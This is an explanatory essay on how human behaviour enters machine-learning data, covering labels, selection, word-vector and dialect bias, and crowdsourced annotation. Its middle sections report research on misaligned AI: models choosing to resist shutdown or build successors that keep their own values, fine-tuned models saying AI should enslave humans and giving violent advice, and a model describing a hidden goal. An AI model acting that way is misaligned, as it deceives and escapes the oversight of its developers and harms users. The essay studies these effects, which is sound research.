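# How human behaviour enters machine learning: training examples, labels and behavioural traces

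## What it means for human behaviour to enter a trained model

In machine learning, a developer supplies examples of a task, and a fitting procedure uses them to produce a program, called a trained model, that performs the task. Older programs followed rules that experts wrote by hand. Many of the examples are records of things people did, such as sentences they wrote, pictures they posted, goods they bought and turns they made while driving. It is usually true that such a model "learned from human behaviour", but the phrase covers uses of behaviour that have little in common. One model may forecast a customer's next purchase from her earlier ones, while another steers a car by copying how a driver steered.

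### Fitting a function to examples

Most of what follows concerns supervised learning. *Machine Learning*, a textbook chapter for social scientists by Ghani and Schierholz, defines this as predicting a value Y from inputs X by fitting a function F, where F(X) = Y. The input X is whatever the model receives, and the label Y is what it ought to return. An input and its label together make a training example. Not every label records behaviour. The chapter describes a project with the Chicago Department of Public Health that predicted which children were at risk of lead poisoning. There, X would hold facts about a child and Y would record whether the child had lead poisoning, which is not a deliberate act by anyone.

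The equation is an aspiration. Two children with identical records may differ in whether they fell ill, so no function can match every label, and training settles for coming close. A loss puts a number on the gap between an output and its label: zero for a perfect match, more for a worse one. Given n examples, training searches for the F that makes the average loss as small as possible:

(1/n) × [loss(F(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(F(xₙ), yₙ)]

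In a neural network, the search adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers this average. The formula does not measure truth or good conduct, so if the labels record a bad habit, the function that reproduces the habit has the lowest loss.

Developers train a model to use it on new cases, so a low loss on the training examples matters only if the model also does well on those cases. Ghani and Schierholz warn of overfitting, in which a model complex enough to fit the noise in its examples does worse on cases outside them. Developers therefore hold some examples back and test the model on those. This helps them catch a model that has fitted noise, but not one that has learned people's habits, because held-back records of the same people contain the same habits. A good test score shows that the model predicts these people well, but not whether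 they acted well.

Three more terms describe how developers train large models today. Pretraining is a long first round of fitting the model to a very large, general collection of data, usually text. Fine-tuning continues the fitting on a smaller set of examples that suit a particular use, such as answering questions. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and changes so that well-rewarded acts become more likely, without needing a correct answer for each input. The reward may come from a person's judgement or reaction, so human behaviour can enter here too.

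### Where a human act can sit

Behaviour is in the input when X, the data the model responds to, includes something a person did. *Linking Human And Machine Behavior* (Hagendorff, 2021), a paper on the ethics of training data, lists keyboard strokes and mouse movements among the signals from which programs infer personality traits. A model trained on such typing data learns to change its output when someone types differently, but does not learn to type.

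Human behaviour serves as the label when a model is trained to match its output to something a person did. If each camera image is labelled with the angle at which the driver held the wheel, the trained model outputs steering angles, and a car that follows them will drive somewhat as the driver did. A specialist who marks a chest X-ray as abnormal also supplies a label by acting, but her act is a deliberate judgement about the image.

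Selection is whatever determines which records exist and which of them reach the training set. An act can affect selection without appearing in any example. Hagendorff cites studies in which people of higher socioeconomic status use chat platforms and social networks less often than others do. A collection of messages from such platforms will underrepresent them, however carefully the developers handle it afterwards. The loss averages only over the examples in the training set, so it does not account for this gap.

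Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) offer an earlier and better-known scheme in *Machine behaviour*, a *Nature* article that proposed studying machines much as biologists study animals. The scheme has three routes by which a machine acquires its behaviour. Engineers make design choices, such as how a network's parts connect or how large each adjustment to the weights is. They also expose the machine to training stimuli, and the choice of data set can change its behaviour substantially. Finally, the machine may learn from its own experience. For example, a trading program that aims at long-term profit can pick up peculiar short-term strategies from its past trades and the market's response to them. Hagendorff adopts the scheme and compares algorithm design to heredity and training stimuli to the environment in which a person grows up.

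Rahwan and colleagues' scheme classifies the causes of machine behaviour, whereas input, label and selection classify the positions that a human act can occupy in a body of records. All of these positions fall within what they call training stimuli, but their category of the machine's own experience also includes human acts. One of their examples is a product recommender that continually updates itself on customers' choices. If the recommender is predicting what people will buy, each purchase serves as a label. Whether the purchases count as stimuli or as experience seems to depend almost entirely on whether an engineer first gathers them into a data set or lets the running system update on them directly.

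Hagendorff observes that human behaviour can enter a model through the labels (Y) as well as the inputs (X). Labels mostly come from paid workers clicking through images, Hagendorff writes, but they can also be "genuine behavioral data", as when developers label video of a car's surroundings by recording what the driver did. Rahwan and colleagues had already counted human-labelled data sets among the training stimuli; Hagendorff adds that people can produce labels without intending to label anything.

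The observation is sound, but the work Hagendorff cites for it is a poor fit. In *Minimizing Supervision for Free-space Segmentation*, Tsutsui, Kerola and colleagues (2017) wanted to train a model to mark the driveable part of a road image without manual annotation, which can take over an hour for all the road-related objects in one street scene. They computed their labels from the images themselves, not from anyone's steering or braking, by assuming that road surface has an even texture and lies near the bottom centre of the picture. Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2016) come closer to what Hagendorff had in mind in *Find Your Own Way*, where they used the recorded routes of a data-collection vehicle to label driveable paths in images.

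In the preprint of *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, Hagendorff (2020) wrote that people's behaviour "becomes" machine behaviour. The introduction to the published version claims only an indirect influence and denies that the two are equivalent, although the passage on labels still uses "becomes". The weaker claim is right, as a little arithmetic shows.

### A stop sign, with invented numbers

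The numbers in this example are invented. Cameras record 1,000 approaches to a stop sign. In 800 of them the driver rolls through, and in 200 the driver stops. To keep things simple, suppose the inputs are all alike, with the same sign, the same daylight and the same empty road, so that the model can only settle on a single probability p of stopping. A common loss for probabilities charges −log p for each record in which the driver stopped and −log(1 − p) for each record in which the driver rolled through. The total is

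−200 log p − 800 log(1 − p)

and it is smallest where 200(1 − p) = 800p, which gives p = 0.2. The fitted model matches the drivers' frequency exactly.

The engineers must still decide how the car turns the fitted probability of stopping, 0.2, into an action. If the car always takes the most likely action, it rolls through every time, even though the drivers stopped once in five approaches. If it instead draws its action at random according to the fitted probability, it stops about as often as the drivers did, but without any driver's reasons for choosing one approach over another. The choice of loss matters too. If the loss were the absolute difference between p and the label, with 1 for stopping and 0 for rolling, the total would be 200(1 − p) + 800p. This is smallest at p = 0, so the fitted probability of stopping would be zero. The same records can therefore produce a car that stops sometimes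 or one that never stops, depending on design choices that have nothing to do with the drivers.

Now an interviewer goes back to the same people, shows them the approaches one by one, and asks whether the car should stop. They say yes 990 times out of 1,000. A model fitted to these answers with the logarithmic loss gives stopping a probability of 0.99, and the car stops. The people have not changed how they drive, and they need not have lied, since someone can believe that a car should stop at a stop sign and still roll through it. The labels differ because the first data set records what people did and the second records what they would endorse.

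One can also get a car that stops without asking anybody anything. Discard the 800 records of rolling through and fit the model to the 200 that remain. The loss now keeps falling as p approaches 1, and the car stops. The labels are still driving actions, taken from the same drivers on the same road, and the whole effect comes from selection. (Hagendorff goes on to propose selecting good behaviour as a general policy.)

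The car that learned from answers and the car that learned from the 200 stops would probably behave differently on a real road. Recordings of stops could include how hard to brake and how far short of the line to halt, which a yes or no answer leaves out. But the 200 stops might come mostly from moments when another car was coming. The filtered data set would then have hardly any examples of an empty junction, and the fitting would do little to determine what the car does at one.

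### Finding the behaviour in a data set

We can find the human behaviour in any data set by asking who acted, whether they knew they were teaching a machine, and whether the act is the input, the label, or the reason the record exists.

A label that seems to describe one person's behaviour can depend on the acts of several people. Ghani and Schierholz mention a project to identify police officers at risk of adverse behaviour, a category that included sustained complaints. A sustained complaint requires a member of the public to complain and an official to uphold the complaint, so a model fitted to such labels predicts the joint result of what the officer, the complainant and the official did. Where people rarely complain, the same conduct may leave no label.

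Whether people knew they were teaching matters because those who know can aim for the correct answer, for what the instructions seem to require, or just to finish. Rahwan and colleagues similarly distinguish active human input from passive observation of everyday behaviour. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since whoever drove the data-collection vehicle for Barnes and colleagues presumably knew what the recording was for, yet taught by driving rather than by answering a question.

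Suppose someone posts a photograph with the hashtag #sunset, and a developer uses it to train a model that predicts hashtags from photographs. The photograph is the input, the hashtag is the label, and the record exists because she decided to post it, so all three come from one person's behaviour. She chose the hashtag deliberately, as an annotator would, but she wrote it for her followers, and nobody had asked her what the picture shows. On another evening she might have tagged much the same view #blessed. Her hashtag is a behavioural trace, a record of someone acting for her own ends, from which the developer has computed a label. A model trained on millions of such posts predicts what people who post pictures like to call them, which often but not always matches what the pictures show. The training data also omits the sunsets that nobody thought worth posting.

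Human behaviour enters differently when a lender uses a customer's purchase history to predict loan default. Her purchases are the input, and she did not make them to instruct the lender's software. The label, default or repayment, is also something she did, or at least something that happened to her, since people default because they lose their jobs as well as because they are careless. The label also depends on someone else's decision to grant the loan, because a lender can observe repayment only on loans it made. An applicant whom a loan officer turned away has a purchase history but no label, and normally drops out of the training set.

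The loan case also shows that behaviour in the label need not lead to imitation. A model fitted to drivers' steering outputs steering, so the car does what the drivers did. When a model is fitted to borrowers' defaults, it outputs a forecast of default, which the lender uses to refuse a loan, an action that none of the borrowers in the data took. Whether a model imitates the people in its labels depends on whether its output is used as an action or as a prediction of someone else's action.

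A sentence in a text corpus used to train language models is unusual because it comes with no separate label. Hagendorff describes the standard arrangement, in which the model predicts the next word of a sentence from the words before it. "The driver stopped at the sign" yields five training examples. In the first, the input is "The" and the label is "driver". In the second, the input is "The driver" and the label is "stopped", which then becomes part of the input in the remaining three. (Actual models work with fragments of words, which makes no difference here.) The writer supplied both the input and the label in every example, most likely while thinking only of readers, and the record exists because somebody published the sentence and somebody else collected it.

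A sentence about a driver who stopped at a stop sign records the writer's behaviour, not the driver's. If 800 in 1,000 drivers roll through a stop sign and hardly anyone writes about it, a model fitted to the text will closely match what people write about stop signs but may differ greatly from what they do at them.

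## Behaviour in the examples: what language models take from human writing

A text corpus records human behaviour, because somebody chose each word in it. Pretraining uses each word as a label in the same way, whether the writer was telling the truth, joking or copying out a recipe.

### One sentence, word by word

A language model takes the words so far and gives every possible next word a probability. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

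P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence of events, so it does not depend on any theory of how people write. Training adjusts the model to make the corpus as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic loss from the stop-sign example, summed over every word in the corpus.

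Suppose someone posts "Nobody stops here anyway" under a photograph of a junction, and a half-trained model gives the four words, in order, the invented probabilities 0.001, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05. Their product is one in ten million, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 16.1. The second word, "stops", adds 4.6 to the loss because the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Adjusting the weights to double this probability lowers the loss by 0.7. The word "stops" then joins the input, as in the earlier example.

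Throughout training, the input consists of what the person wrote, even where the model would have chosen different words. When the model generates text, the program draws the next word from the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats.

### A range of writers

The earlier words in a text usually reveal something about its writer, and a model that uses those clues gets a lower loss. A model that had learned the habits of one average person would predict badly, because hardly any text is by an average person. The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* gives the example of an unfinished review by someone who has used a moisturiser for six weeks and whose skin used to feel tight and flaky. Finishing the review plausibly requires some idea of who the reviewer is.

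A language model's likely answer to the question "Do you stop at the sign on Mill Lane if nothing is coming?" depends on the text before it. After the opening "Driving theory practice, question 14", a likely continuation is "Yes, you must come to a complete stop." After "Honest answers only, no police in this thread", it is something like "lol, never have". Each continuation matches what people tend to write in that context, so neither is a mistake.

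Some invented numbers show how the opening does its work. Suppose the question turns up equally often in driving handbooks and in chats between local drivers. Handbook writers answer that one should stop 98 times in 100, and chatting drivers 30 times in 100. Given the question alone, the best prediction for "stop" is halfway between, at 0.64. Now put in front of it an opening that is 50 times as common in chats as in handbooks. The chance that this is a chat rises to 50/51, and the prediction falls to 0.31. With an opening that is 50 times as common in handbooks, it rises to 0.97. In general, with a standing for a kind of writer,

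P(answer | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) × P(answer | text, a)

The figure of 0.64 describes neither group, and a good model would output it only where the text gave no clue.

The equation describes how a perfect predictor of this corpus would behave, but only experiments can show whether a trained network contains anything like a list of writers with a weight for each. The corpus also includes the words of fictional characters. A novelist who writes a poisoner's lines supplies labels for how poisoners talk, or at least for how novelists think poisoners talk.

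### Associations that nobody set out to teach

Before language models could hold a conversation, researchers looked for human attitudes in word vectors. A program computes each word's vector, a list of numbers, from the words that appear near it in a corpus. One of those researchers explained in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* that each word becomes a point in a 300-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan asked in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* whether such vectors reproduce the results of the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people pair, say, a group of names with pleasant words.

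Vectors have no reaction times, so the researchers used the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

If A contains pleasant words and B unpleasant ones, a positive s means that w is closer to the pleasant words. To compare two groups of names, researchers calculate the difference between the groups' associations, then shuffle the names between the groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

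The vectors came from a corpus of 840 billion words, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019). European-American names were closer to the pleasant words than African-American names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) supports this result with a different list of words, but found no clear difference in the sentiment attached to men's and women's names. Male terms such as "brother" and "grandfather" were closer to the words for science than female terms were, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022).

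People wrote nearly all of that web text, and probably few of them meant to record an attitude to names. The vectors do not show how the attitude got in, because one page of open contempt can move a name in the same direction as a thousand offhand remarks. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the score mixes explicit with implicit bias, so agreement with a reaction-time test does not establish that the vectors reflect unconscious bias.

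Word vectors also average over writers, since each word has a single vector no matter who uses it. Language models respond to context, which allows a more precise test. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues varied the dialect of short texts in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes how they gave models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked for predictions about the writers, without mentioning race. In one setting, the standard versions were translations of the same tweets, so the dialect changed while the meaning stayed the same.

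Gupta reports in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* that the models produced words like "brilliant" and "ambitious" when asked openly about Black people, but "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" when given text in African American English with no mention of race. According to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, human monitoring had curbed the overt racism that models absorbed from their training text but had not reduced the dialect prejudice. A plausible explanation is that the corrective examples mostly named the group, so the models' responses to a tweet in dialect, which doesn't name it, may have changed little after pretraining.

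Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* lists GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, RoBERTa and T5 among the tested models. The newest of these dates from 2023, and developers have since replaced it several times. The result may therefore not hold for current assistants, and checking would require running the same paired texts through them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested instead whether text can change how a model acts as well as the associations it makes.

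### What people write about machines

Anyone who writes a story about a murderous computer supplies an example of how a computer behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such writing makes a model misaligned, meaning disposed to act against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and varied only the text about AI.

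The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed non-human minds as evil. For two more, they kept the ordinary text and added about 1 per cent of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned option in one model's added documents and the aligned option in the other's. The researchers then prompted each model to act as an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the assistant must design its successor either to follow the developers' specification or to preserve the assistant's own values. The added documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The figures are the share of misaligned choices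 before any further training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with similar added documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Models wrote all of the nearly 15 million added documents, and another model wrote the questions, so only the comparison between the top two rows bears directly on what people write. The fall from 40 to 22 per cent on the held-back questions is large, but the filter was imprecise. It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining data, so the two corpora differed in more than their treatment of AI. The researchers also trained each model only once, because further runs from different random starting points would have cost too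 much.

The evidence that documents about misaligned AI make models behave worse is weaker than the evidence that documents about aligned AI make them behave better. Extra documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on questions that resembled the documents, but not on others. Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training, the later rounds of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Afterwards, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, although adding such documents only near the end of pretraining did leave a lasting increase in misalignment. The model trained on extra documents about aligned AI kept its advantage after post-training. Under a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest conduct, it chose badly 9 per cent of the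 time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

Choosing between two written options is very different from acting. Especially before post-training, the questions measure how the model predicts a text about an AI assistant will continue. But the assistant's behaviour consists of the model's continuations of such texts, so these predictions matter.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

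Tice and colleagues changed what a model read about AI. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent misalignment* that training on examples that mentioned neither AI nor morals changed a model's conduct. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also told users that AI should enslave humans, and gave violent advice to people with ordinary problems.

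The later journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave none. When the more capable GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned, the rate was about 50 per cent.

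Control models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did those fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The effect was also absent in a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. Only the request differed in this last case, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the effect.

Other groups have reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 per cent and in models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Betley and colleagues produced it by training on number sequences alone. A model instructed to be evil had generated the sequences, and the instruction was removed before training. The effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. They also found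 it in a base model, which had only been pretrained, so the effect does not depend on post-training.

In most of this work, a language model graded the answers, using fixed cut-offs for what counts as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research of this kind often relies on vague concepts, fragile data sets and too few causal tests, and so overinterprets model outputs. Their criticism of the methods is fair, but the effect is probably not an artefact of the grading. In one study with the same grading set-up, two human annotators agreed with the model's grades 91 and 93 per cent of the time.

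### Who wrote the examples

Although people wrote most of the text on which all these models were pretrained, machines wrote nearly all the text that later made them misbehave. Betley and colleagues describe their coding tasks as synthetic, GPT-4o generated the number sequences, and a Claude model wrote the harmful medical, legal and security advice that several replications share. Emergent misalignment is therefore not an example of a model learning bad conduct directly from badly behaved people.

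*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigated what human writing contributes. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable kind of content. In four openly available models, fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and requests to drop all restraint. The researchers then strengthened single features directly in models that behaved well. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3, a Google model, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning.

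They next ran a million web documents through the models to see which ones activated these features most. The top documents often featured fictional villains or accounts of coercion, and many came from blogs and fan pages. Fine-tuning on these documents produced few misaligned answers when a model had tidied but not rewritten them, even though such writing may be where the features come from. The highest rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that by then was producing incoherent text 32 per cent of the time. When a model instead turned the same documents into new questions and answers, the rate reached 10.4 per cent, with under 10 per cent incoherence. Questions and answers built from random documents gave 4.0 per cent in the same model, so the villainous content does contribute.

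Vetter and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, nobody has produced the effect by fine-tuning on human data. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on incorrect answers from people and, as Betley and colleagues describe the result, found broad misalignment closely tied to incoherence. The disagreement may be mostly about how misaligned answers are counted. Vetter and colleagues exclude answers below a coherence threshold, so a model that is both misaligned and incoherent gets a low misalignment score.

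Their experiment also does not separate two possible explanations. The machine-written pairs differ from the web pages both in their question-and-answer format and in being written by a machine. To separate the two, someone would have to write the same content by hand as instructions and replies, which Vetter and colleagues leave for later work.

### Inferring the author

The equation for a range of writers offers one possible explanation of why training on insecure code leads to talk of enslaving humanity. People who slip flaws into a stranger's code without telling them are unlikely to be kind and competent. On this account, fine-tuning changes how likely each kind of writer is to be speaking in the assistant's turn, P(a | text), but mostly leaves alone what each kind would say, P(answer | text, a). The malicious talk then comes from text about malicious people that the model saw in pretraining.

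In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The three are researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They do not claim the idea is original, but their paper is the fullest current statement of it. For any training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that input, and they predict that training will move the Assistant towards that character.

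This explains the result of the control in which the user had asked for insecure code, since supplying what someone requests is not a sign of malice. It also fits two other results. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might. And when Marks and colleagues started a Claude model's reply with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded.

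Evidence also comes from inside the networks. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that controls emergent misalignment, and in pretraining text the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona structure from models before any fine-tuning, then tests whether misalignment disappears when that structure is removed and appears when it is injected. On one of the paper's measures, however, writing style scored within 2 per cent of persona, and the case for persona over style depends on a separate test. The paper also leaves open the possibility that the extracted structure partly overlaps with the model's representation of the Assistant.

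Much of this evidence also fits explanations in which the model doesn't infer an author. Betley and colleagues suggest that many harmful behaviours may share the same internal features, so that training one of them strengthens the rest. Calling such a feature a persona is informative only if it also carries other traits of a character, such as a tone of voice or a set of beliefs. Alternatively, general harmfulness may be the easiest change that fits the examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in search of runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong cases. Both the easiest-change explanation and the inferred-author explanation predict this result. Their other main result fits the inferred-author explanation somewhat better. They could use a model's internal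 activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, and that this damage produces the misaligned answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test in which a model is fine-tuned on harmful examples while any change in how it answers questionnaires in the voices of other characters is penalised. If the Assistant still turns malicious while the other characters stay distinct, collapse is not needed to explain the misalignment. I think some existing results already count modestly against collapse. Wang and colleagues could reverse the misalignment with a small amount of harmless training data, even on unrelated subjects, and it would be surprising if so little training repaired that kind of damage.

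 Against that, when Vetter and colleagues suppressed misalignment by adjusting single features, the incoherence remained, so fine-tuning may do some damage as well.

If fine-tuning works by supplying evidence about the speaker, then putting the same examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, should have a similar effect. The evidence is mixed. According to a referee's summary in the *Peer Review File* for the journal article, the effect did not appear with in-context learning, but Vetter and colleagues cite later work by Afonin and colleagues in which narrow examples in a prompt did produce broad misalignment. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses probes that read from a network's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. In a Llama model, emergent misalignment greatly changed the direction that separates true from false, leaving it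 with a cosine of about 0.58 with the original. A change of speaker alone would not obviously do that, although the inferred-author account makes no firm prediction about it.

Marks and colleagues themselves reject the strictest version, on which a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task and a plan to poison a city's water, and had the model complete the user's sentence. It chose the side that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the other side 1 per cent of the time. Across many variants of the test, the base model typically gave the two sides near-even odds. Post-training had changed how the model completed the user's text, even though that text was not the Assistant's.

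The persona selection account can also accommodate cases that don't seem to fit it. When an assistant states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute this to a limited model playing its character badly. That may be right, but if the account can explain every inhuman error this way, it needs predictions that could prove false. One possible prediction concerns reinforcement learning, which needs no human text to imitate. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like personas. A commenter on its LessWrong copy expects such training to distort the existing persona, whereas the selection account predicts that the model would switch to a new one.

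## Labels given on purpose: annotation and preference judgements

Annotators know that somebody wants a label from them, whereas the people whose writing fills a pretraining corpus were mostly writing for other people. An annotator reads an instruction, looks at an item such as a photograph or a comment, and chooses an answer, usually from a fixed list, in limited time and for pay. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), about 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made the roughly 14 million annotations in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Developers of language models also buy annotations for post-training.

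### Fifteen seconds an item

For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers answer yes-or-no questions about 8,000 images and comments. Each item went to 20 workers under each of three sets of instructions, which makes 480,000 judgements, each consisting of three or four answers. The researchers paid about $23,800 in all and aimed for a wage of at least $12 an hour, which comes to about five cents and fifteen seconds per judgement.

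Workers paid per item earn more by working faster, and they earn no more for a doubtful case than for an obvious one. Balagopalan and colleagues inserted attention checks and admitted only workers whose earlier customers had approved over 98 per cent of their work, to keep out people who click at random. Such rules also give careful workers a reason to guess which answer the customer expects.

The fixed list causes trouble when an item doesn't fit it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They used a trained model's predictions to flag doubtful labels, then showed each flagged item (or, in the two largest collections, a sample) to five Mechanical Turk workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with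 it. In ImageNet's validation set, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong by this test. Most workers agreed on a single replacement for only about half of these images (1,428). For 597, most saw both the object in the label and the one the model had proposed, and for 293 most saw neither. The workers reached no majority on the other 598.

Northcutt and colleagues estimate that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels are wrong across the ten collections, ranging from 0.15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to 10 per cent for a set of quick drawings. The true figures may be higher, because the workers checked only flagged items. About half of the flagged items turned out to be labelled correctly.

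On the mislabelled test images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had apparently learned patterns in the annotators' errors, which would not have been possible if the errors were purely random. Correcting the errors did not change the overall ranking of models on ImageNet, but in a noisier collection, a developer who trusted the original labels could pick the worse model.

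### From several answers to one label

Developers often ask several people to label each item and then combine the answers, most simply by majority vote. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this method implicitly treats all annotators as equally reliable and their answers as statistically independent. If two careless annotators make the same mistake, they outvote a careful one.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model of annotator error in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were studying errors in patients' records, where nobody could look up the right answer. Their model gives each annotator a table of error rates, known as a confusion matrix, which holds the probability of each answer given each possible true label. It assumes that, for a given true label, annotators make mistakes independently of one another.

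Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal watch 1,000 clips of cars at a stop sign and say whether each car stopped or rolled through. If a share d of the cars stopped, Bayes' rule gives

P(stopped | answers) = d × S / [d × S + (1 − d) × R]

where S is the product of the three annotators' probabilities of giving their answers if the car stopped, and R is the same product if it rolled. This would settle every clip if anyone knew d and the error rates. Conversely, anyone who knew which cars had stopped could find the error rates by counting. Dawid and Skene's procedure alternates between the two:

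1. Start with provisional labels, for instance from a majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as true, and count how often each annotator gives each answer to each kind of clip. The share labelled "stopped" gives d.
3. Use these figures in the formula to get a new probability for every clip.
4. Count again, with a clip that has a 69 per cent chance of being a stop counting as 0.69 of a stop and 0.31 of a roll. Repeat until the figures settle.

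The clip counts below are invented. In this example, 200 cars stopped, and Ann is right 95 per cent of the time. Ben and Cal work in a hurry, and each recognises 90 per cent of the stops but also says "stopped" for 40 per cent of the cars that rolled.

| Who answered "stopped" | Clips | Majority label | Chance of a stop, first round | Chance of a stop, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 160 | Stopped | 99% | 96% |
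| Ann and one other | 54 | Stopped | 83% | 66% |
| Ann alone | 16 | Rolled | 14% | 13% |
| Ben and Cal, but not Ann | 130 | Stopped | 69% | 7% |
| Ben alone or Cal alone | 366 | Rolled | 7% | 1% |
| Nobody | 274 | Rolled | under 1% | under 1% |

At first the procedure underestimates Ann's accuracy. The majority vote counts her as wrong on the 130 clips where Ben and Cal outvoted her, so she seems to recognise only 62 per cent of the stops. But Ben and Cal contradict each other on 420 clips, which would be unlikely if both were accurate. Over repeated rounds, the estimated chance that the car stopped in each of those 130 clips falls from 69 per cent to 57, 51 and 47, and eventually to 7. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". With these numbers, the majority vote mislabels about 150 clips, Ann alone about 50, and the final estimates about 38.

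Without outside information, estimating d and the annotators' error rates on a yes-or-no question requires at least three annotators. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns (d and two error rates per annotator). Two annotators give three numbers for five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a case with two annotators, both language models that classify comments in program code. The researchers started the estimation procedure from 400 human labels and built in an expectation that each model would usually be right.

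The independence assumption is hard to check from the answers alone. If Ben copied Cal, the procedure would treat their perfect agreement as evidence of accuracy and give both of them more weight than Ann. Two language models trained on much the same text may also share mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the procedure may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting labels. The procedure also needs a lot of data when there are many possible answers, since with 1,000 categories each annotator's table has a million entries.

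### When annotators disagree about values

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every item has one true label, which annotators report with varying degrees of error. This is reasonable when the question is whether a car stopped. But two people can both understand a comment and still disagree about whether it is offensive, and the model treats that disagreement as error by at least one of them. If most annotators share an outlook, the estimated "true" labels will tend to follow it, and the model will rate annotators who consistently see things differently as unreliable. It then gives their answers less weight, or even counts them as evidence for the opposite label.

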